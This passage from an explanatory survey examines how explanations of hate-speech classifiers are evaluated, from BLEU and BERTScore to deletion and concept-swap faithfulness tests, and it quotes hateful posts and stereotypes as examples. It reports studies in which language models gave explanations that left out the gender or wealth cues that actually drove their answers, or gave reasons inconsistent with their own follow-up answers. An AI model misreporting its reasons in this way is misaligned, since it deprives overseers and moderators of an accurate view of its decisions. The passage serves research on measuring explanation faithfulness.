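The reference for the deportation tweet is "Illegal immigrants should get deported". Suppose a model writes "Illegal immigrants should get protected". Four of the five words in each sentence match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8, although the model's sentence means the opposite. "Undocumented foreigners ought to be expelled" means the same as the reference but shares no words with it, so it scores 0.

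ROUGE-L also takes word order into account. It finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and calculates precision, recall and F1 from the length of that series. In the "protected" example, the series is "illegal immigrants should get", so the F1 is again 0.8. Counting shared words regardless of order gives "Immigrants threaten Americans" and "Americans threaten immigrants" an F1 of 1, but ROUGE-L gives them 0.33 because only one word can match in order.

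BLEU comes from machine translation and compares runs of one to four words. For each length, it calculates the share of the explanation's runs that also occur in the reference. Each run in the reference can match only once, so repeating "immigrants" five times doesn't raise the score. BLEU then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the result if the explanation is shorter than the reference. For "protected", the shares are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, so the geometric mean is the fourth root of 0.2, or 0.67.

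If a text shares no run of four words with the reference, the product is zero. This is very common with sentences this short, so researchers often smooth the counts or report BLEU-1, which uses only single words. The table shows F1 and unsmoothed BLEU for several explanations of the deportation tweet. ROUGE-L happens to equal the plain F1 in every row.

| Explanation | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal immigrants should not get deported | 0.91 | 0 |
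| Illegal immigrants should get protected | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Illegal immigrants should get deported and Democrats should have no say | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Immigrants are not Americans (GPT-2) | 0.22 | 0 |
| Immigrants are taking over society (BART) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Undocumented foreigners ought to be expelled | 0 | 0 |

The third explanation is arguably the best of the six, since it covers the attack on Democrats that the reference leaves out. But its extra words lower its precision, and it scores worse than "protected" on both measures. Similarity to a reference can reflect socio-cultural accuracy only where the annotator wrote down the relevant background.

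Some datasets, including SBIC, have several references per post, and researchers usually keep the score for the closest one. This helps, but annotators can still miss a stereotype. *Tox-BART* (Yadav, Masud et al., 2024) gives the example of a joke in which someone thinks a woman is a lesbian because she has short hair. The punchline is that she can't be, because she isn't obese. The annotators wrote that lesbian women are fat and unattractive. The model wrote that lesbians have short hair, which is also a stereotype in the joke, but no reference mentions it.

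### Comparing word vectors

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) presents a metric designed to handle paraphrases better than BLEU does. In its example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the correct paraphrase, "consumers prefer imported cars", because the wrong sentence shares more words with the reference.

BERTScore first runs both texts through a language model such as BERT, which turns each word (or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers. The list depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different numbers in a sentence about rivers and one about loans. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way. BERTScore then matches each word to the most similar word in the other text. The matching is "greedy": every word takes its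 best partner, even if another word has already taken it. If the reference has k words with vectors x₁ to xₖ, and the explanation has m words with vectors y₁ to yₘ, then

recall = (1/k) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

precision = (1/m) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

and the final score is their F1. "Expelled" can now earn credit for "deported", and "undocumented foreigners" can earn some for "illegal immigrants".

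The same formula shows why the explanation with "protected" still scores high. Four of the reference's five words also appear in the explanation. If those four pairs had a similarity of exactly 1 and the best match for "deported" had a similarity of s, recall would be (4 + s)/5, which is at least 0.8 unless s is negative. The changed word also shifts its neighbours' vectors slightly, but the average can still be high despite one bad match.

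Raw BERTScores are hard to read because they fall in a narrow range. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They average the scores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b, then replace each score R with (R − b)/(1 − b), so that unrelated texts score around 0. Rescaling keeps the scores in the same order, but a rescaled 0.85 indicates much greater similarity than a raw 0.85.

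In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) use BERT to encode the reference and the explanation together as one vector, from which a final layer predicts a human rating. They first made about 6.5 million variants of Wikipedia sentences by damaging or paraphrasing them. They trained BLEURT to predict several automatic measures for each original and its variant, including BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and a classifier's estimate of whether the two sentences contradict each other. They then trained it on human ratings, mainly of translated news. BLEURT can therefore learn to give some differences more weight than others, unlike BERTScore, which takes a plain average. But ratings of news translations contain little information about what makes a good explanation of a racist joke.

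### Negation and opposites

Explanations that call a tweet hateful or not hateful can differ by a single word, so a useful score has to reflect that difference. Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, tested this by changing one word at a time in 100 restaurant reviews. Some changes reversed the sentiment and others didn't. In "Their pizza is the best, if you like thin crusted pizza", replacing "crusted" with "layer" gave a BERTScore of 0.90, and replacing "best" with "worst" gave 0.86. Across all the reviews, average scores for the two kinds of change differed by at most three points out of 100 on every metric tested.

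This happens because language models learn similar vectors for words that appear in similar contexts, and opposites such as "great" and "terrible" appear in nearly the same contexts. "Deported" and "protected" probably do too, at least in tweets about immigration.

Saadany and Orăsan also found real translations that BERTScore ranked in the wrong order. One translation changed a tweet's "amount of happiness" to "amount of anger" and scored 0.89. Another kept its tweet's meaning but began with "My love is" instead of "Sweetie" and scored 0.52. BERTScore did better on average with English tweets that Twitter's software had translated into another language, where its scores fell as the sentiment errors got worse. The problem is worst when a text matches the reference almost exactly but changes a word that is crucial to the meaning.

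Negation causes a similar problem, because an explanation that repeats the reference but adds "not" still has a match for every reference word. Recall stays close to 1 and precision drops only slightly. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) reviews several earlier tests in which BERTScore and similar metrics gave negated sentences high scores. BLEURT's training included contradiction, but its later version, BLEURT-20, still gave 0.67 to a sentence that both paraphrased and negated its reference.

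Anschütz and colleagues trained a version of BLEURT called NegBLEURT on thousands of negated sentences. On a set of deliberately damaged translations, a negation lowered BLEURT-20's score by 0.15, compared with 0.81 for an unrelated sentence. For NegBLEURT, the drops were 0.93 and 1.64, so it treats negation as a much more serious error. However, the drop for a wrong gender shrank from 0.10 to 0.02. For explanations of misogynistic posts, where gender is often central, that loss would outweigh the gain. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found the same weakness in BERTScore, whose score could remain almost unchanged when "he", "she" and "they" were swapped.

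### Social bias in the vectors

In other sentences, BERTScore reacts strongly to pronouns when they should not affect the score. *BERTScore is Unfair* (Sun et al., 2022) tested pairs of sentences that differ only in a word for gender, race, religion, age, physical appearance or socioeconomic status. Both sentences in a pair should score the same because they match the reference equally well.

One reference reads "The carpenter made a desk for the clerk because the clerk needed a desk". When Sun and colleagues replaced the second "the clerk" with "she", the BERTScore was 70.1, and with "he" it was 38.9. In a sentence about a satisfied chief who tipped the housekeeper, "he" scored 63.4 and "she" 43.0. These scores are rescaled so that 0 is the lowest in the test set and 100 the highest, which exaggerates the raw gaps. Even so, the average gender gap was between 7 and 21 points for the five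 metrics built on language models, and under 1.3 for the five that count words or characters. BLEURT had the largest bias overall, and Sun and colleagues suspect this came from the human ratings it was trained on.

They traced one case in a related metric, MoverScore. It matched "she" with "nurse" in the reference, while the best match for "he" was "the". The language model had learned the stereotype that nurses are women, so the metric scored the text with "she" higher.

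The average gap counts differences in either direction, so it measures how much an irrelevant identity word changes the score, not how often the stereotypical version scores higher. The sentences were not explanations of hateful posts, but the finding suggests a problem with using BERTScore to check stereotype awareness. An explanation that names the wrong group might still get credit if the language model associates that group with the stereotype. Sun and colleagues reduced the bias by adding small trained components to the language model, and the metrics still worked well for evaluating text.

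### Single explanations and whole systems

Two studies compared these scores with people's ratings of hate speech explanations, and their results seem contradictory at first. In *Chain of Explanation*, Huang and colleagues correlated each metric with the ratings of 68 individual explanations. Di Bonaventura and colleagues ranked whole systems by human scores and by each metric, then compared the rankings. The table gives the Spearman correlations. METEOR is a word-matching score that also accepts synonyms and different forms of the same word.

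| | Huang and colleagues: informativeness | Huang and colleagues: clarity | Di Bonaventura and colleagues: Latent Hatred | Di Bonaventura and colleagues: HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (BLEU-1 for Huang) | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| ROUGE (ROUGE-L for Huang) | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| METEOR | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| BLEURT | 0.50 | 0.41 | – | – |

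In Huang's results, BERTScore is barely better than BLEU-1, which counts the words an explanation shares with the reference. BERTScore's correlation with the informativeness ratings is 0.34, but with 68 explanations the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.1 to 0.5, so its small lead over BLEU-1 could easily be chance. BLEURT looks better, but at a correlation of 0.50 it still ranks many explanations differently from the raters. The raters also agreed only weakly with each other, which limits how well any metric could have done.

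Di Bonaventura's 0.80 and 0.91 are for comparisons between systems, not single explanations. Suppose readers rate system A's three explanations 1, 2 and 3, and a metric scores them 30, 20 and 10. Readers rate system B's explanations 4, 5 and 6, and the metric scores them 60, 50 and 40. Both the readers and the metric give B the higher average, but the metric reverses the readers' order within each system. This example is extreme, but errors on single explanations do tend to cancel out when researchers average over many of them. Huang's metric scores all came from one model, BART, so differences between systems could not improve their agreement with readers' ratings.

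Machine translation shows the same gap on a much larger scale. These are the correlations that Zhang, Kishore and colleagues report for translations into English:

| | BLEU, whole systems | BERTScore, whole systems | BLEU, single sentences | BERTScore, single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From German | 0.971 | 0.999 | 0.415 | 0.550 |
| From Czech | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.233 | 0.404 |
| From Chinese | 0.978 | 0.988 | 0.178 | 0.264 |
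| From Turkish | 0.657 | 0.499 | 0.145 | 0.292 |

The columns use Pearson correlations for systems and Kendall correlations for sentences. Kendall's coefficient is usually lower, so the true gap is smaller than it looks, though still large. The Turkish results are a reason for caution, because there were only five systems and BERTScore ranked them poorly even though it beat BLEU on single sentences.

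Averaging is one reason Di Bonaventura's figures are higher. Another is that the human raters partly judged similarity to the reference, which is what the metrics measure. The 15 participants, all AI researchers, worked from a sample of 70 posts. For each post, they first said whether the reference explained it correctly. If it did, they rated three generated explanations from 1 to 3 with respect to that reference. Huang's raters scored informativeness and clarity instead.

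The systems probably varied a lot in quality, too. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested four models from the FLAN-T5 and Llama 2 era with several kinds of prompt, and trained some versions of Llama 2 on the task. It is easy to distinguish a good system from a very bad one. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), which tested metrics on translations of the ancient physician Galen, found that the metrics' correlation with human judgment depended closely on how widely translation quality varied. Two strong 2026 models may differ too little for BERTScore to show which is better.

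The references also had a fixed format. For HateXplain, they listed the hateful words after a standard opening, and for every harmless post they read "The text does not contain abusive content." A model trained on these references could match the reference for a harmless post perfectly just by classifying the post correctly. Part of the high correlation may arise because similarity scores separate systems that had learned the format from systems that hadn't.

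Other research on single explanations agrees more with Huang. *e-ViL* (2021) compared metrics with human ratings of 3,566 explanations of answers about images. On one dataset, where the explanations were more speculative and could take more forms, BLEU and ROUGE had no significant correlation with the ratings. *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) had 26 people rate replies to hateful posts for relevance, factuality and other qualities. Their ratings had no significant correlation with BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L or BERTScore. A reply to a hateful post can take more forms than an explanation of one, so this is a harder test for these metrics.

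### Inflated scores and bad references

A metric can rank systems well and still give misleading scores. BERTScore tended to score explanations higher than Di Bonaventura's participants did, while the other metrics tended to score them lower. For one version of the model FLAN-Alpaca, BERTScore was over 70% and METEOR under 20%. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) similarly found that BERTScore exceeded the human rating of simplified legal texts 82% of the time.

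Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest using several metrics and assuming that the truth lies somewhere between BERTScore and BLEU. That range doesn't mean much because the two scores have no common unit. The inflation matters when someone reads 70% as "mostly right" or sets a minimum score for showing explanations to moderators, but not when researchers only want to know which of two systems is better.

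The participants also rejected 38.55% of the references. The format may be partly responsible, since a list of slurs explains little. But a metric can't detect a bad reference, so outputs that repeat the reference's mistakes score highest. The participants rated generated explanations only where they had accepted the reference, so the correlations of 0.80 and 0.91 don't cover the remaining posts.

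### Higher scores without better explanations

Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with quality. When Huang and colleagues added the group a tweet targets to BART's prompt, BLEU-1 rose from 45.5 to 61.8 and BERTScore from 59.8 to 70.6. But ElSherief and colleagues had asked their annotators to write references in patterns such as "GROUP are", so the reference usually contains the group's name, and a model can match those words by copying them from the prompt. The explanations may also have improved, but nobody rated the ones BART wrote without the group in its prompt.

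The Tox-BART study allows a direct comparison between metrics and human ratings. Tox-BART is a version of BART that also receives labels from a toxicity classifier, such as "threat" or "insult". Yadav and colleagues compared it with GPT-3.5 on SBIC and had 20 volunteers rate both models' explanations of 17 posts.

| | Tox-BART | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 64.9 | 37.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 63.8 | 15.4 |
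| BERTScore | 64.5 | 90.1 |
| Specificity (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.27 |
| Similarity to the reference (1–5) | 3.47 | 2.78 |
| Names the right group | 78% | 49% |

BERTScore is 26 points higher for GPT-3.5 than for Tox-BART, but the volunteers preferred Tox-BART on every quality, including similarity to the reference, which BERTScore is supposed to measure. The cruder word-counting metrics ranked the two models in the same order as the volunteers did.

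Yadav and colleagues attribute misleadingly high similarity scores to generic wording. For a joke about black people shoplifting, one reference was "black people steal". Tox-BART wrote "black people are thieves", and GPT-3.5 wrote "Racist stereotype about black people." GPT-3.5's answer doesn't say what the stereotype is, but its words are close enough in meaning to the reference to score well.

That can't be the full explanation, because on Latent Hatred the two models' BERTScores were almost equal, at 89.5 and 90.1. Blank text may be another cause. Yadav and colleagues found that some SBIC posts have no reference and that the models sometimes generated nothing. BERTScore has no words to match in those cases, so how the software handles blanks could change the average a lot.

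A further test shows that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better explanations. The researchers flipped the "severely toxic" label, which gave Tox-BART false information about the posts. BLEU rose from 64.9 to 74.6 and BERTScore from 64.5 to 83.9. They think the false label led the model to state stereotypes more explicitly. That might make its explanations more useful, or it might make the model find stereotypes everywhere. Finding out which would require human ratings of the new explanations.

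### What the scores are good for

Despite these faults, researchers have good reasons to keep using the metrics. The metrics are fast: Zhang, Kishore and colleagues scored 2,998 translations with BERTScore in 15.6 seconds on a single graphics card, and with BLEU in 5.4 seconds. A team can check a model many times during training, which would be impractical with human raters. The same text also gets the same score every time if the software and settings don't change, and nobody has to read thousands of hateful posts to do the scoring.

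The scores are most useful for detecting large differences and components that have no effect. Earlier work tried to improve explanations by giving the model facts from a knowledge graph, a database of linked concepts. Yadav and colleagues replaced the 20 most relevant facts with the 20 least relevant, and then with random ones. BERTScore on SBIC was 80.4 with the most relevant facts, 81.0 with the least relevant and 81.6 with the random ones. An insensitive metric could produce the same pattern, so two people checked a sample of the facts. They found even the supposedly relevant ones mostly useless for explaining the posts, which supports the BERTScore result.

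Researchers still use BERTScore on HateXplain. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) tested whether models explain non-English posts better when they write the explanation in English. BERTScore agreed with a simpler overlap measure in 42 of 48 comparisons across three tasks. This agreement makes it less likely that the conclusions depend on the choice of metric, but it is weaker evidence that either metric measures quality, because both compare the output with the same human annotations. The paper also warns that the multilingual model used to compute its BERTScores favours English, which could distort results for languages such as Hindi and Bengali.

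### Why similarity cannot measure faithfulness

Every score in this family is computed only from the reference and the generated explanation, not from the model that classified the post. One classifier might flag the deportation tweet because of the word "illegal", and another because of the letters "depo". If both come with the explanation "Illegal immigrants should get deported", it scores a perfect 1 in both cases, although the classifiers made their decisions for different reasons. These scores also can't measure causal grounding, because the program that computes them never alters the post or reruns the classifier.

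A faithful explanation can score badly. "I flagged this because it contains the word illegal" accurately describes the first classifier's decision, but it shares only one word with the reference and gets an F1 of 0.14. Better word vectors wouldn't fix this, because the annotator wrote down what the tweet implies without knowing about the classifier, which may not have existed yet. Similarity would measure faithfulness only if the reference described the classifier's actual reasons, and writing such a reference would require already knowing them.

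This may not bother every user. Eleven of Di Bonaventura's 15 participants said a good explanation should fit human reasoning, while three said it should fit the model's. For those 11, similarity to a good reference is at least a sensible goal.

In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations with higher BERTScores are more useful to a classifier. They trained two versions of GPT-2 to explain answers to commonsense questions, then gave the explanations to a separate classifier that had to pick the right answer. The first version's explanations had a BERTScore of 0.31 and the second's had 0.25. After training on each set, the classifier was right 46.0% of the time with the first and 46.8% with the second. People also preferred the first version's explanations, so their ratings were no better than BERTScore at predicting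 which explanations would help the classifier more.

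## Testing whether the cited evidence caused the decision

Researchers usually test whether the words cited in an explanation caused the decision by deleting them and running the classifier again. If the classifier's confidence barely changes, it probably didn't need those words. The test needs no reference explanation or human raters, and it works whether the verdict was right or wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg insist that evaluation should not depend on whether the verdict was right, because a test based on correct labels would favour explanations of what the classifier should have done.

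### Removing the cited words

The two standard measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for rationales. Let p(x) be the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen label when it reads the whole post x, and let r be the cited words. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning the classifier loses confidence without the cited words. It also has low sufficiency, meaning the classifier stays almost as confident when given only those words. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because the score measures how much confidence drops, so the best scores are near zero or below.

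Suppose a post reads "look at them all queuing again, immigrants are parasites", and the explanation cites the last three words. With invented numbers, the classifier might give these probabilities for "hateful":

| What the classifier reads | Probability |
|---|---|
| The whole post | 0.92 |
| The post without the cited words | 0.35 |
| Only the cited words | 0.88 |

Comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57 and sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, so the explanation does well on both. Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the classifier became more confident without the cited evidence, which suggests that the explanation is wrong.

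Deleting almost any words can slightly lower a classifier's confidence, so DeYoung and colleagues also report scores for words chosen at random. These are their results for a film review classifier. Agreement is high when the method gives high ranks to the words people marked.

| How the words were chosen | Agreement with human-marked words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier's attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
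| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| At random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The words LIME selects match the human-marked ones barely better than random words do, but removing them affects the classifier's prediction most. The words that look best to people are therefore not always the ones the classifier used. LIME has an advantage in this test because it selects words by altering the text and checking how the prediction changes, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures.

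Scores also depend on how many words the researchers delete. DeYoung and colleagues either delete as many words as people marked on average, or average the results for deleting the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Those percentages suit long documents better than posts, because 1% of an average HateXplain post, which has 23 words, is less than one word.

### When no single word matters

Implicit hate is harder to test. Here are invented results for the deportation tweet:

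| Words removed | Probability of "hateful" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | – |
| "illegal" | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| "immigrants" | 0.76 | 0.05 |
| "americans" | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| "depo" | 0.79 | 0.02 |
| All four | 0.30 | 0.51 |

The classifier may well have flagged the tweet because the tweet portrays immigrants as outsiders who should be expelled. But no single deletion shows this, because the remaining words still convey the idea. Deletion tests often assume that each part of a text contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this assumption but don't endorse it, and it can fail when, as in this tweet, several parts of a text convey the same idea.

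Deleting all the cited words together solves part of the problem, but it doesn't detect irrelevant words among them. An explanation that also cited "opinion" would probably still get about 0.51. And some explanations rely on facts that are not in the post, such as what "depo" is short for, so there is nothing to delete.

### Broken sentences and hidden probabilities

After all four deletions, the tweet reads "are not dems have no right to an opinion". A training set of complete posts contains little text like this, so a classifier trained on it may lose confidence because the sentence is broken rather than because the evidence is gone. Deletion can also reverse a post's meaning, as removing "not" would make the tweet call illegal immigrants Americans.

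*LIME-LLM* (2026) describes a version of LIME in which a language model replaces words while keeping the sentence fluent. On HateXplain it scored 0.627 on the ROC measure, where guessing gives 0.5, while ordinary LIME scored 0.336. The paper attributes ordinary LIME's result to the nonsensical text left after it deletes a slur. Another method, which paraphrased whole sentences, scored 0.480 and failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the posts. The paper suggests that safety filters may have contributed to this low score, since the paraphrasing model had to rewrite toxic text.

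Fluent replacement also has a problem, because the choice of new word can affect the result. Changing "parasites" to "guests" turns an insult into a friendly remark, while "visitors" is more neutral, so the two replacements could give the same explanation different scores.

Both measures also need the classifier's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide. Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. If a model labels a post hateful in 46 of 50 runs, the estimate is 0.92. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.06, so with 50 runs researchers could easily detect the fall of 0.57 in the first example but couldn't distinguish the 0.04 from zero.

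### Changing a concept instead of a word

Researchers can also change one subject of a text, such as the political party or the targeted group, and leave the rest alone. In the deportation tweet, they could replace "dems" with "republicans". If the model then classified the tweet as hateful much less often, the party would be part of the reason for its decision, and an explanation that never mentioned the party would be incomplete.

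*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea into a measure of faithfulness. In the opening example, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 which of two people was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman 70% of the time, although she now had the other candidate's age and skills. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender.

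The full method has four steps:

1. A second language model, GPT-4o in these experiments, lists the concepts in a question, such as the people's wealth or what they were doing.
2. It rewrites the question to remove one concept or to swap it between the people.
3. The model under test answers every version 50 times and explains each answer.
4. GPT-4o checks which concepts each explanation presents as reasons.

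The causal effect of a concept is the average difference between the model's answers before and after the change. Matton and colleagues measure it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(y) is the share of answers y to the original question and Q(y) is the share after the change, then

divergence = Σ Q(y) × log(Q(y) / P(y))

A concept's effect on the model's answers is 0 if the two answer distributions are the same, and it grows as they diverge. The explanation-implied effect is the share of explanations that give the concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the Pearson correlation between the two effects across a question's concepts, so it is high when the explanations mostly mention the concepts that change the model's answers.

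One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model has to say who is generally incompetent, and "Undetermined" is one of the options.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentioned | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
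| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o always mentioned what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, but never mentioned their wealth, which affected its answers most. The plain correlation for the three concepts is −0.5, but the reported score is −0.34 because the statistical model also uses information from the other questions. GPT-3.5 almost never mentioned wealth either, yet it scored 0.72, so a model can score high despite a serious omission.

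Both models nearly always answered "undetermined" and said that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, both often chose the man who had asked for help, even though the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues conclude that the mention of wealth had triggered safety training, which the explanations left out. A moderation model might likewise call a post "ambiguous" when it was cautious because the post mentioned a minority.

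Across 30 questions on social bias, faithfulness was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The 90% intervals are wide (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the order could easily be different on other questions. All three models are long out of date, but the method is still useful because it needs only the model's answers, not its probabilities.

The method requires many model answers, though. A post with three concepts, each removed once and swapped once, has seven versions including the original, which means 350 answers at 50 per version. Matton and colleagues also report occasional errors by GPT-4o and problems with concepts that depend on each other. If someone replaces "illegal immigrants" in the deportation tweet with "Texans", the demand for deportation stops making sense, and the model may react to that rather than to the change of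 group.

### Turning free text into testable claims

Deletion tests need a list of words, which a free-text explanation doesn't always provide. If an explanation says that the deportation tweet treats immigrants as outsiders, one researcher might match this to "not americans" and another to "illegal immigrants" and "depo", and the explanation would get different scores. Hu and Lee's HateXScore avoids this by requiring explanations to quote the post. Concept tests don't need exact words, but they still rely on a language model to identify what the explanation implies.

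Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, argue that tests that alter the input are poorly suited to toxicity, partly because meaningful altered versions are hard to write. They instead prompt the model for a verdict and a list of reasons, then ask whether the list is complete. If the model called the post toxic, they also ask whether each reason would be enough on its own. If it called the post harmless, they leave out one reason at a time and ask whether the others are still enough.

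The study tested three Llama models and an 8-billion-parameter Ministral model on five datasets. The models' explanations looked plausible, but their answers to follow-up questions were often inconsistent with the reasons they had given. This inconsistency is a useful warning sign, but the test can't show whether a stated reason caused the decision, because a model could answer consistently with an invented reason. The rule about toxic posts is also too strict for some implicit hate. "It is about immigrants" and "it demands deportation" may justify a verdict together when neither would alone, so a model could lose points for a sensible answer.

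### Results in English and Portuguese

Muscato and colleagues applied the deletion measures to hate speech classifiers in two languages. They used HateXplain for English and, for Portuguese, HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians. The classifiers were versions of BERT, and their attention weights served as rationales.

The study compares two ways of training with the words that people marked. Masked Rationale Prediction (MRP) teaches the model to predict the marked words before it learns to classify posts. Supervised Rational Attention (SRA) teaches classification and also penalises attention that differs from the human marks. These are the results for training on majority labels and majority rationales:

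| | English, MRP | English, SRA | Portuguese, MRP | Portuguese, SRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.704 | 0.696 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Overlap with human-marked words (F1) | 0.504 | 0.651 | 0.552 | 0.745 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.479 | 0.417 | 0.158 | 0.454 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.067 | −0.013 | 0.046 | −0.036 |

SRA's rationales are more plausible in both languages, as expected from its training. They are also more faithful in Portuguese, but in English a different method scores best on each of the two faithfulness measures. MRP's Portuguese scores show the same pattern as the deportation tweet, in that the cited words alone nearly preserve the classifier's confidence, but so does the rest of the comment without them, presumably because the evidence occurs more than once.

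Muscato and colleagues also tried to preserve disagreement between annotators, for example by giving a word more weight if more people had marked it. This often improved the scores, but not always. In English, one such version of SRA had the highest overlap with human-marked words, at 0.681. In Portuguese, the version trained on majority choices scored higher.

Across the trained versions, comprehensiveness and sufficiency had a correlation of −0.52 in English and −0.74 in Portuguese. Because low sufficiency is good, these negative correlations mean that versions that did well on one measure tended to do well on the other. Muscato and colleagues mistakenly call this a trade-off.

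The English agreement, however, depends on one of the ten versions, a version of MRP that has both the lowest comprehensiveness (0.260) and the highest sufficiency (0.293). Without it, the correlation in the published scores is about +0.19, which would be a slight trade-off. In Portuguese, the correlation stays at −0.60 or stronger whichever version is left out.

The ordinary and "soft" forms of the same measure conflict more clearly. The soft form weakens each word's vector in proportion to its importance instead of deleting the word. Ordinary and soft sufficiency had a correlation of −0.46 in English and −0.21 in Portuguese, so versions that looked better on one tended to look worse on the other. Ordinary and soft comprehensiveness had a correlation of 0.41 in English but only 0.01 in Portuguese. A paper that reports "sufficiency" therefore has to specify which form it used.

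### Gains that don't carry over

If several metrics measured the same quality, training a model to do better on one should improve its scores on the others. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a framework called FaithMATE. For each question, they sampled several chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), scored them with one metric, and trained the model either to prefer the best chain to the worst or to imitate the best. They then scored the trained model with the other metrics.

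Four of the metrics alter the chain and measure how much the probability of the answer changes. One cuts the chain short, another replaces it with meaningless symbols, and a third, Adding Mistake, inserts an error. For these three, the chain counts as more faithful if the probability drops further. The fourth, Paraphrasing, rewords part of the chain, and the answer should stay the same.

Training on one of these metrics improved the score on another in 45 of 72 cases on science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions, compared with about 36 expected by chance for each. The metrics therefore seem somewhat related, but a gain on one is weak evidence of a gain on another. Training on Adding Mistake lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun, Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained to react to errors may also react to harmless rewording.

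Another metric measures whether the answer changes after the model unlearns the knowledge behind a reasoning step. Training on this metric transferred better to other metrics, improving scores on those that alter or analyse the text in 24 of 30 cases on science questions and 23 of 25 on logic questions.

The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and none of them explained hate speech. Explanations in this field also often come after the verdict. Even so, when a model is trained on comprehensiveness, a better comprehensiveness score does not by itself show that its explanations are more faithful in general.

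### Faithfulness scores and hidden bias

One reason to want faithful explanations is to catch a classifier that treats groups differently. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested whether methods with better faithfulness scores are better at catching this. They took online comments that mention a racial group and measured how much each prediction changed when they swapped the group for another. They then checked whether the methods gave the group's name more weight in the comments where the prediction changed more. The last column shows the correlation between that weight and the change in prediction for BERT. The faithfulness scores are in percentage points.

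| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Correlation with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DecompX | 16.08 | −2.77 | 0.40 |
| Occlusion | 13.16 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| Attention | 4.50 | 3.20 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion, ignoring direction | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Occlusion removes each word in turn and records the change in the prediction. One version ignores the direction of the change, so its top words can include both words that make a comment look toxic and words that make it look harmless. Deleting them can push the prediction both ways, which probably explains this version's low comprehensiveness. It still revealed bias better than all the other methods, while DecompX, which had the best faithfulness scores, revealed bias less well than simple attention.

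The pattern was similar for Qwen3-4B, a small language model. The researchers used two versions of a method called integrated gradients, which differ only in how they reduce several numbers per word to one. One version did better on both faithfulness measures, but its correlation with bias was 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the other.

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues give two reasons why an explanation method's faithfulness score may not show how well it detects bias. First, faithfulness scores cover every word in a comment, while bias detection depends only on the group's name. Second, faithfulness tests hide words, while the bias test swaps one group for another. A classifier's decision might depend on whether a group is mentioned but not on which one, so hiding the name would change the decision and swapping it would not. For a bias audit, swapping groups directly makes more sense than choosing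 an explanation method by its comprehensiveness.

The language model's own explanations were a weaker guide. The researchers asked Qwen3-4B to choose five words to explain each prediction. When its list included a group's name, swapping the group changed the prediction by 3.55 percentage points on average, compared with 1.49 when it didn't. Splitting the predictions by a simple gradient score instead separated them much more sharply, with average changes of 5.02 and 0.09 points.

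### What raters cannot see

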